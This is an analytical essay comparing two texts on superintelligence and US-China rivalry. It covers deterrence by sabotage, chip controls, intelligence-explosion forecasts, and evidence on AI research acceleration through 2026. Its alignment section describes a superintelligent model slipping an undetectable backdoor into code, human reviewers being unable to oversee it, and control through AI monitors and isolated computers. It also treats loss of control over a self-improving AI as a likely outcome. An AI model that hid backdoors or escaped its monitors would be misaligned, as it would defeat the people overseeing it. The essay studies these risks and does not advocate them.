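# Superintelligence as a Race Between States: "Situational Awareness" and "Superintelligence Strategy"

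## Two documents on superintelligence and the rivalry of states

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, discuss how states will behave as artificial intelligence matches and then surpasses human ability. The authors agree that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the state that controlled it great power over its rivals. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must therefore build it before China does, and that the federal government will end up in charge of the effort. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals would sabotage any such effort before it succeeded, and they propose a stable standoff based on that threat.

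### The authors and their interests

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on a team that looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Decoder, he disputes this and says he only showed a largely harmless document to three outside researchers and had earlier warned the company about gaps in its security. "Situational Awareness" came out two months after he was fired. Its title refers to the few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, who he believed understood what was coming. He wrote that he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so readers cannot check all of it.

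"Situational Awareness" found readers quickly. Axios warned that the 165-page essay relied on a good deal of speculation and projection, but considered it a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling one another (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). In 2025, the journalist Sharon Goldman credited Aschenbrenner with outsize influence from Silicon Valley to Washington (*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*).

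"Superintelligence Strategy" appeared in March 2025, and its authors were already prominent. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and advised Elon Musk's xAI and Wang's Scale AI. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and had since advised the US government on AI and defence. He took over the rocket company Relativity Space in the month the paper was published. Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, until June 2025, when he left to become chief AI officer at Meta. Strategists and AI safety researchers replied to the paper within weeks, mostly to ask whether the threat of sabotage it describes would work.

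Several of the writers had a financial stake in the outcome. Scale AI held US military contracts, and Schmidt had invested in AI companies and founded a maker of military drones, which "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that Western states manufacture in quantity. Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund, named after his essay, that bet on companies that would profit from AI. Its assets peaked at about $45 billion, according to CNBC figures cited by The Decoder, and it lost roughly $35 billion in two weeks of late July 2026, according to The Free Press. The fund lost money because AI shares fell and, as Semafor reported, the banks that had lent against its holdings put pressure on it. These losses do not test the essay's forecasts of what AI systems and governments would do, and a rising share price would not have shown that superintelligence was near.

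### AGI, superintelligence and deterrence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human. People use the term loosely, and Hendrycks and colleagues would rather drop it because the abilities of AI systems develop unevenly. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but still miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". They advise governments to watch for three specific abilities instead: sophisticated hacking, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Aschenbrenner keeps the term AGI, but his main test is whether an AI can do the job of an AI researcher. Although they differ over the term, both texts treat the automation of AI research as the likely path to superintelligence.

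Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The best-known case is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other could still destroy it in return. MAD therefore depends on weapons that can survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on hidden submarines and mobile launchers.

Superintelligence might remove that protection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could reveal the position of submarines, pinpoint mobile launchers, or make possible a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. A state with such capabilities would hold what they call a strategic monopoly, complete dominance over all other states, including those with nuclear weapons. They also describe a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure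 but leave its nuclear deterrent intact. They do not estimate how likely any of these conjectures is. Their argument may only require that a rival government take them seriously, since governments have considered preventive attacks out of fear. The United States, for example, considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

### The two arguments

Aschenbrenner argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" if the computing power used to train AI keeps growing steadily, algorithms keep becoming more efficient, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of trained models. Hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could then do AI research, compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and produce superintelligence. Whoever had it would gain a decisive military and economic advantage, and a lead of a few months might decide a conflict. He considers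 China a contender, especially because American laboratories guard their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal them. In his view, a private company can neither withstand that espionage nor be trusted with such a weapon, so he predicts that the US government will step in by 2027 or 2028 with an effort he calls The Project. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he insists that he is mainly describing what will happen, though he also calls it the only sane option.

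"Superintelligence Strategy," by Hendrycks and colleagues, considers how rivals would respond to a state that rushes toward superintelligence. The rivals have reason to stop the project, because they would be in danger if the state lost control of the AI and at its mercy if it kept control. They also have the means, from spying and hacking to missile strikes, and the large datacenters such a project needs are very hard to protect. A government that understands this will expect an attack and decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already roughly describes the position of the major powers. They intend the standoff to be temporary and to give states time to agree on inspections, grow richer from ordinary AI, and perhaps one day develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

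### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Deterrence of this kind is the first of three parts in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It may work, but only on governments that have something to lose. The second part, nonproliferation, concerns terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their intentions are harder to influence, so the paper argues that the great powers should limit their capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had little expertise, and a similar group with an AI tutor in virology might do far more harm. Defenders would be slow to respond because a new vaccine takes time and the software that runs power grids and waterworks can go unpatched for years.

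"Superintelligence Strategy" first proposes that governments treat the specialised chips used to train and run AI like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit datacenters to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. A chip can also establish its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it from several known points. That is enough to tell which country it is in, and the chip could shut itself down if it were in the wrong one. The authors concede that smugglers would still get some chips through. They expect China to see the point of such controls too, much as the United States saw the point of paying to secure Russian nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

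"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes protecting model weights, the numbers that a training run produces and that make up the finished AI. Anyone who obtains them can run the system and strip out its safeguards, and no one can recall them once they are public. The paper calls on companies to restrict access to the weights and screen their staff, and on states to agree never to release the weights of an AI with expert-level virology skills. These measures are meant to keep out only terrorists and disloyal insiders. The paper argues that security strong enough to defeat the Chinese state would take years and drive away much of the talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, considers the threat of Chinese theft almost sufficient reason by itself for a government project. The race looks more winnable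 if the leader can keep a rival superpower from stealing its model, since otherwise there may be no lead worth racing for.

The last group of measures covers AI systems that companies offer to the public through their own services. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit risky functions to verified customers such as virologists. Governments would test these safeguards. "Superintelligence Strategy" favors legal liability over a licensing scheme, because good practice changes from year to year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up.

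The case for tracking chips rests on the close link between computing power and ability. "Superintelligence Strategy" cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power behind a model and its performance on standard tests. But algorithms also improve, by about half an order of magnitude a year according to "Situational Awareness". If that is right, the computing power needed for any given ability falls by a factor of about three every year, and an AI that takes a giant datacenter to train today could before long be trained in a much smaller, less conspicuous one. "Superintelligence Strategy" accepts that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, and presents it as a way to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

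### Chips, drones and the competitive state

The third part, competitiveness, covers the strength a state needs as AI changes the world, and its most pressing concern is Taiwan. When the paper appeared, the West depended on the island for its high-end AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues report that many analysts see at least a one-in-ten chance that China will invade within a decade. An invasion would hurt the West more than China, which has been spending heavily on its own chip factories, and could turn an American lead in AI into a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call for subsidised factories at home, despite the higher cost, and easier immigration for AI scientists.

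"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends that armed forces secure a supply of drones that does not depend on Chinese manufacturers, and that they bring AI into command systems while requiring explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, should take reasonable care, tell no outright lies and stay loyal to the person they serve, and each should have an identifier that links it to a legally responsible owner. To soften the effects of automation, the paper suggests a tax on AI services and, more unusually, a personal share of computing power that each citizen could use or lease out. These proposals do not depend on MAIM, so a government could build the recommended chip factories without adopting the policy of sabotage.

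### From the essay to the Commission, and to the reply

An official proposal appeared between the two texts. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, sent lawmakers its annual report on 19 November 2024 with the approval of all twelve members. The first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Companies in AI, cloud computing and datacenters would receive multiyear government contracts, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which gives orders top priority. The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay and resembles its central forecast, though the timing alone does not show that he inspired it. Axios (2025) noted broad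 support in both parties for outcompeting China.

The Commission's definition of AGI blurs the distinction drawn above. Its AGI would match or exceed humans in all cognitive domains, and would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second condition is close to superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues interpret it that way. They describe the plan as a bid for strategic monopoly, run from a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily spot and a rival could attack before the work was finished. They say China would not wait passively for the result.

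"Superintelligence Strategy" adds the compound and the word "monopoly", neither of which appears in the USCC recommendation. This weakens the criticism a little, because a programme spread over several companies' existing datacenters would be harder to single out than one site in the desert. The main objection still holds, because a government that announces a race to build machines better than the best human minds can hardly expect its chief rival to assume its intentions are modest.

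"Superintelligence Strategy" also rejects two other strategies. It argues that leaving AI development and the chip trade unrestricted would arm terrorists and adversaries. A voluntary pause would fail, it says, because armies want the abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause, and because no state could verify that the others had stopped.

*Superintelligence Strategy* mentions Aschenbrenner only in an appendix, where it cites his essay as an example of "aggressive calls to seize strategic monopoly through superintelligence". He would probably reject that label, since he writes of a coalition of democracies and of a lead large enough to leave time for safety. But he also wants the United States to enforce limits on what other countries may build, which China might see as much the same thing as seeking a monopoly. He also recognizes the danger central to the later paper, writing in *IV.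 The Project* that the Project will have to protect its datacenters against sabotage "or outright attack". He lists this among the jobs that only a government can do, while Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any government can do it.

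## The intelligence explosion: how AGI is supposed to become superintelligence

Aschenbrenner predicts AGI by extending trends that were already several years old when he wrote. His forecast of superintelligence is bolder, because he has to estimate what a workforce of automated AI researchers could achieve before one exists. The forecast is about how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI, not whether anyone could control it.

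### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. One OOM is a tenfold increase, so five OOMs are a 100,000-fold increase. A developer can gain one OOM by training with ten times as many chips, or by finding an algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the chips. He estimates that better algorithms and growth in computing power had each been adding half an OOM a year, for a total of one. At that pace, the four years from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2027 would bring four OOMs. In the "Situational Awareness" chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he assumes about five, with training clusters growing nearly a thousandfold by 2027, which is faster than the trend.

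Further gains come from what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling, which means removing limits on what a trained model can do, for example by giving it tools or time to reason. A count of effective compute can miss much of the improvement between models, as an example from OpenAI shows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for getting things right.

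OOMs measure the inputs to a model. To describe its capabilities, Aschenbrenner compares models to schoolchildren. GPT-2 was a preschooler and GPT-4, about five OOMs later, was a smart high-schooler, so another five OOMs should lead to something like an expert. These ages can't be calculated from the OOMs, and the comparison is loose. GPT-2 had read far more than any preschooler, and GPT-4 could miscount the letters in "strawberry", which few high-schoolers would do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Test scores can rank models but don't measure how much better one is than another. Without such a scale, nobody can calculate whether five more OOMs will produce as large an improvement as the last five did. The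 trend in inputs was a good reason to expect much better models by 2027, but Aschenbrenner's claim that they would be able to do a researcher's job was a judgement.

### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI to automate only one job, that of AI researchers. They read papers, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results, all on a computer, so slow progress in robotics or biology would not delay the automation of their work. He adds that some of the field's biggest advances were simple, and that one amounted to fixing a bug.

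Aschenbrenner bases his estimate of the workforce on chips. He expects AI companies to own the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, by 2027, at a cost of about a dollar an hour each. OpenAI charged three cents for a thousand tokens from GPT-4 Turbo (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). At that price a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the whole fleet could produce about a trillion an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that equals nearly 200 million people thinking day and night. Aschenbrenner sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of about 100 million people. Together they would produce about 14 trillion tokens a day, roughly half of what a cleaned-up copy of the public web contains.

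A laboratory could also run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that one copy running k² times as fast can replace k³ parallel copies. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. If the models start at five times human speed, 100 million copies could be replaced by 800,000 working at 125 times human speed.

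This estimate is rough. It uses the price of GPT-4 Turbo as the cost of running a far more capable system, and its figure of 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue is a guess. But even if the estimate were 100 times too high, there would still be a million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory in 2024.

Aschenbrenner estimates that research effort would rise about a million-fold, but infers only a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress, from half an order of magnitude a year to five. Ten is the sixth root of a million, so each tenfold increase in effort would speed up progress by less than 50%. He calls the tenfold estimate conservative, and it may be, but he does not derive it. He notes instead that some human researchers get ten times as much done as others with the same computing power, and cites colleagues' guesses that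 avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would save a factor of three to ten. His claim that superintelligence follows within a year depends on the tenfold speedup, and a fivefold speedup would make it two years.

### What could slow it down

Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck. Automated researchers would have no more chips than their human predecessors, so they might spend most of their time waiting for results. He accepts that this rules out an overnight explosion, but thinks the automated researchers could get ten times as much out of each chip. They could learn a lot from small experiments. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, trained the original on eight chips in a few days. After the expected growth in effective compute, a laboratory could run 100,000 experiments at the scale of GPT-4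 in a year. Automated researchers could also spend the equivalent of a month checking each experiment before starting it, and any efficiency they discovered would free chips for more tests. Full training runs take months, but a laboratory could give up one of its five OOMs to finish a run in days.

Aschenbrenner finds his friend James Bradbury's version of this objection the most compelling. Bradbury asks why, if more researchers would speed up progress so much, tens of thousands of machine learning academics contribute so little to the most advanced models, while perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories do most of the work. His explanation is that the academics lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of them are comparable to laboratory staff, that most worked on other subjects until recently, and that they do not know the unpublished details of how the laboratories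 train models. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but did not pull ahead. The point about unpublished details seems to me to partly support Bradbury, since the laboratories presumably learned many of those details by running expensive experiments.

Some parts of the job may also resist automation. If people still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, and the rest has to wait for them, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however quick the machines are. Aschenbrenner expects such a tail of difficult tasks to cause a delay of a couple of years. He offers a slower timetable to allow for it:

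| Period | State of automation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | AI engineers with blind spots in other areas | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027–28 | AI researchers that can do over 90 percent of the job | 3 times or more |
| 2028–29 | Full automation, leading to superintelligence | 10 times or more |

Algorithms cannot improve forever. Twenty-five more OOMs would mean training GPT-4 with about ten arithmetic operations, which is absurd. Aschenbrenner thinks five more are possible because the field had gained about that many in the previous decade, mostly through simple changes, and because people learn from far less data than AI models need. The human example shows that more efficient learning is physically possible, but it gives little indication of how soon anyone will achieve it.

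Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so 100 million automated researchers might be just enough to keep progress going at its old rate. Aschenbrenner agrees that each further tenfold improvement takes more work than the last. But he estimates that algorithms improved a hundredfold in four years while research effort at a leading laboratory grew at most tenfold. He argues that thousands of researchers might therefore be enough to maintain the old rate for another four years, and that it would be a strange coincidence if 100 million achieved no more than that.

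### Diminishing returns and the parameter r

A burst of progress could still stall if each improvement made the next one much harder. Economists measure this with a returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, applies this kind of model to a case in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

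When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. In the simplest form of the model, efficiency A depends on cumulative research effort R as A = Rʳ, and effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A. Doublings of efficiency come faster and faster only if r is greater than 1. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, until progress reaches some physical limit. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is one half, each takes twice as long as the last. Aschenbrenner's figures, a hundredfold improvement from a tenfold rise in effort, imply an r of 2.

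Forethought estimates that language models become twice as efficient about every six months, a compromise between about eight months for the computing power needed to train them and about four for the cost of running them. So r is above 1 if research effort takes longer than six months to double, and Forethought concludes that it probably does. The eight-month figure, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, is highly uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled once a year, r would be 2 on Forethought's six-month figure but anywhere from 0.9 to 2.4 across Epoch's interval, and the bottom of that range is too low for an explosion.

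Better measurements of efficiency would not answer one sceptical objection. The historical gains came while laboratories were acquiring more chips as well as more researchers, so crediting them all to research effort makes r too high for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed. On the strictest view, the scarcer input limits progress, and a million extra researchers sharing the same chips would add very little. Forethought treats fixed computing power and the length of training runs as the two major obstacles, and answers that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for both experiments and training. That helps only if small experiments remain informative. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), allows that much progress may depend on algorithms whose advantages appear only at a larger scale, which researchers with a fixed stock of chips could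 not reach.

Aschenbrenner's argument does not require r to exceed 1. If r were one half, a million-fold rise in cumulative effort would still yield three OOMs under the formula above before progress became very slow. He compares this to a country that suddenly raised its spending on science from 1 to 20 percent of national income, where growth would return to its old rate only after decades of rapid progress.

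### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research by a population of AIs. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI each do research at 100 times human pace. Together they are equivalent to a million human researchers, a hundredth of Aschenbrenner's number.

A recursion might not become an explosion. If r is well below 1, progress could level off after an early burst, even with no people involved in the research. Progress can also accelerate without a recursion, while people still direct the AIs that do much of the work. A rival government watching from outside would struggle to tell these cases apart, and even the laboratory running a recursion might not know at the start whether progress would level off.

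### The forecasts and the evidence to December 2026

Aschenbrenner's date for AGI, 2027, is still ahead. The clearest evidence that AI is moving towards AGI comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*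 (2026).

Progress was faster than some specialists expected. On software tasks, the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, when the best model managed about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for a new Claude model was about 12 hours, so she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She warned that the tests had become noisy at that level, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

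These results come mostly from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Ordinary work inside AI companies is also messier than the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is serious for a forecast about research, where choosing a good question can matter more than writing correct code. It also fits Aschenbrenner's warning about a tail of tasks that are hard to automate.

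Pretraining loss is closer to what Aschenbrenner was counting, because it improves with effective compute and leaves out most unhobbling. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models in November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. AI-assisted research might be responsible, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once.

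Broader indexes of capability show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that the discrepancy might arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A sevenfold change in the curve's slope therefore does not mean that AI has accelerated sevenfold.

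METR had better access to the effects of automated research at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many tests. It also reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. That would put AI's contribution at about 1.7 times, within the range that Aschenbrenner's slower timetable gives for 2026–27. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

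METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. The figure also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread from 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The cause then was probably models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and Anthropic may simply have had the same gain a year later. Epoch AI adds that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Lewis's point about scales also applies, because "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress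 at the top as at the bottom.

Davidson takes the METR estimate as strong evidence that full automation is near and moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. Anthropic's growth in computing power had not accelerated, so if extra AI labour doubled the pace, the strictest view, that scarce chips stop extra labour from speeding up research, must be wrong. Chips could still become the limit later. Davidson also argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should conclude that research effort yields more progress than they had thought. I find that less convincing if nostalgebraist is right, because a one-off gain from a new training method is weak evidence about the next gain.

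By their own accounts, the laboratories use AI heavily but under human direction. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human research. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), citing OpenAI's figures, reports that by November agents could complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75 percent of one kind of complex coding task. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost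 certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Three agent-days for each human day is far below the 100,000 or more automated researchers per human that Aschenbrenner's explosion requires, although the number could rise quickly once agents need less supervision. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a few months after his date, and even that system would work under human supervision. The tenfold speedup has therefore not been tested, since he expects it only after full automation. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates further. At three times the old rate, the five OOMs that Aschenbrenner fits into one year would take more than three years.

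## The Project: the case for a government effort to stay ahead of China

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner describes the government effort he expects by 2027 or 2028. The leading Western laboratories would merge their work, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the democracies would form a coalition. The companies would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and he compares the merger to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

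The laboratories could remain private companies. Aschenbrenner compares them to Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which work under contract for the Defense Department, and suggests a joint venture between cloud companies, laboratories and the government. He does not rule out nationalisation, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an essay on a personal blog, overstates his plan by calling it the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.

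Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would help build the system. The model for this coalition is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects.

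### Prediction and recommendation

Aschenbrenner both predicts and recommends The Project, and the two claims need different evidence. The prediction will come true if officials come to believe that superintelligence is near and decisive, even if they are wrong, but the recommendation is sound only if that belief is correct and a government project would handle the danger better than the alternatives.

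Aschenbrenner bases his prediction on cases in which Washington acted late and then on a huge scale. In early 2020, Congress went from near-indifference about Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941, the month the United States entered the Second World War. The bomb is the closer precedent, because the government paid for it before anyone knew how to build one. But Aschenbrenner needs a substitute for the shock of entering the war. He suggests a frightening demonstration of AI hacking, or the discovery of Chinese spies in an American laboratory.

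The case for a government project has four premises: a lead in superintelligence would be decisive, China could take that lead, a comfortable lead would help people keep control of the AI, and only a government can protect and command the project.

### How much a lead is worth

In the "Situational Awareness" chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what better technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and stealth. If superintelligence compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could give the same advantage. After a very fast intelligence explosion, a few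 months might be enough, because the leader could disable armed forces with older technology by hacking them.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, and the coalition had already built the equipment it used. A state with a new design would still have to manufacture it. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubt that a small lead would be decisive. On a numbered scale of AI capability, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Followers can also catch up cheaply, for example by training their own models on the outputs of the leader's models.

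An intelligence explosion might take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone could follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. The claim that a lead of months matters therefore depends on a very fast explosion, which nobody has observed, and on the leader staying in control throughout.

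### China's routes to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner thought China could build larger datacenters than the United States. Chinese factories could already make chips with 7-nanometre technology, the generation Nvidia used for the A100, and he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He considered this affordable because making the chips is only a small part of a datacenter's cost. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

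So far, chips have limited China more than energy has, because the country has plenty of energy but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI datacenters had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares single sites, so it is a better guide to the largest possible training run than to the two countries' total computing power.

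China's other route is theft. Aschenbrenner estimates that the algorithmic secrets of American laboratories would help China as much as having at least ten times the computing power. He thinks China would have the practical skill to use them, because its engineers already train large models and someone could explain the key ideas in an hour's call. But stolen algorithms would only make each Chinese chip as productive as an American one. If the Americans had fourteen times as many chips, as the Epoch figure suggests for the largest sites, they would keep that advantage.

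Stolen model weights would be more dangerous. With a fourteenth of the chips, China could still run about seven million copies of an automated researcher, compared with the 100 million that Aschenbrenner expects in the United States. If extra research effort speeds up progress as little as he assumes for the intelligence explosion, the American project would advance only about 1.6 times as fast as the Chinese one. This calculation leaves out the chips needed for experiments, where China's shortage would hurt more, but it shows why he most fears the theft of an automated researcher.

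China may not be trying to win such a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports the view that it is. Aschenbrenner argues that China has not yet woken up to AGI. He compares it to Google, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. The possibility that China could catch up quickly is a reason to prepare for a Chinese effort, but it does not show that one is under way.

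### Spending the lead on alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. Laboratories have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they like. In the "Situational Awareness" chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner explains why this method will fail for superintelligence. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, a human rater can't tell whether the code contains a backdoor.

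He believes the problem can be solved in two stages. Researchers would first align systems somewhat smarter than themselves. They could use AI assistants to point out suspicious passages in a model's output, read the model's written reasoning, and study whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones. He had helped test a version of this last idea at OpenAI, where a strong model supervised by a weaker one did better than its supervisor but fell short of its full ability. Millions of these trusted systems would then work out how to align their successors. Developers would keep the AI on computers with no outside connection, and might use as much computing power to monitor it as to run it.

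Because all this takes time, Aschenbrenner wants a lead of two years. The leader could then stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment. He expects that a leader only two months ahead would race on without pausing.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start an intelligence recursion at full speed, because present safeguards are unreliable and nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking the disaster they are trying to prevent. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Leaders who feared defeat by a rival might accept a greater than 10 percent chance of losing control.

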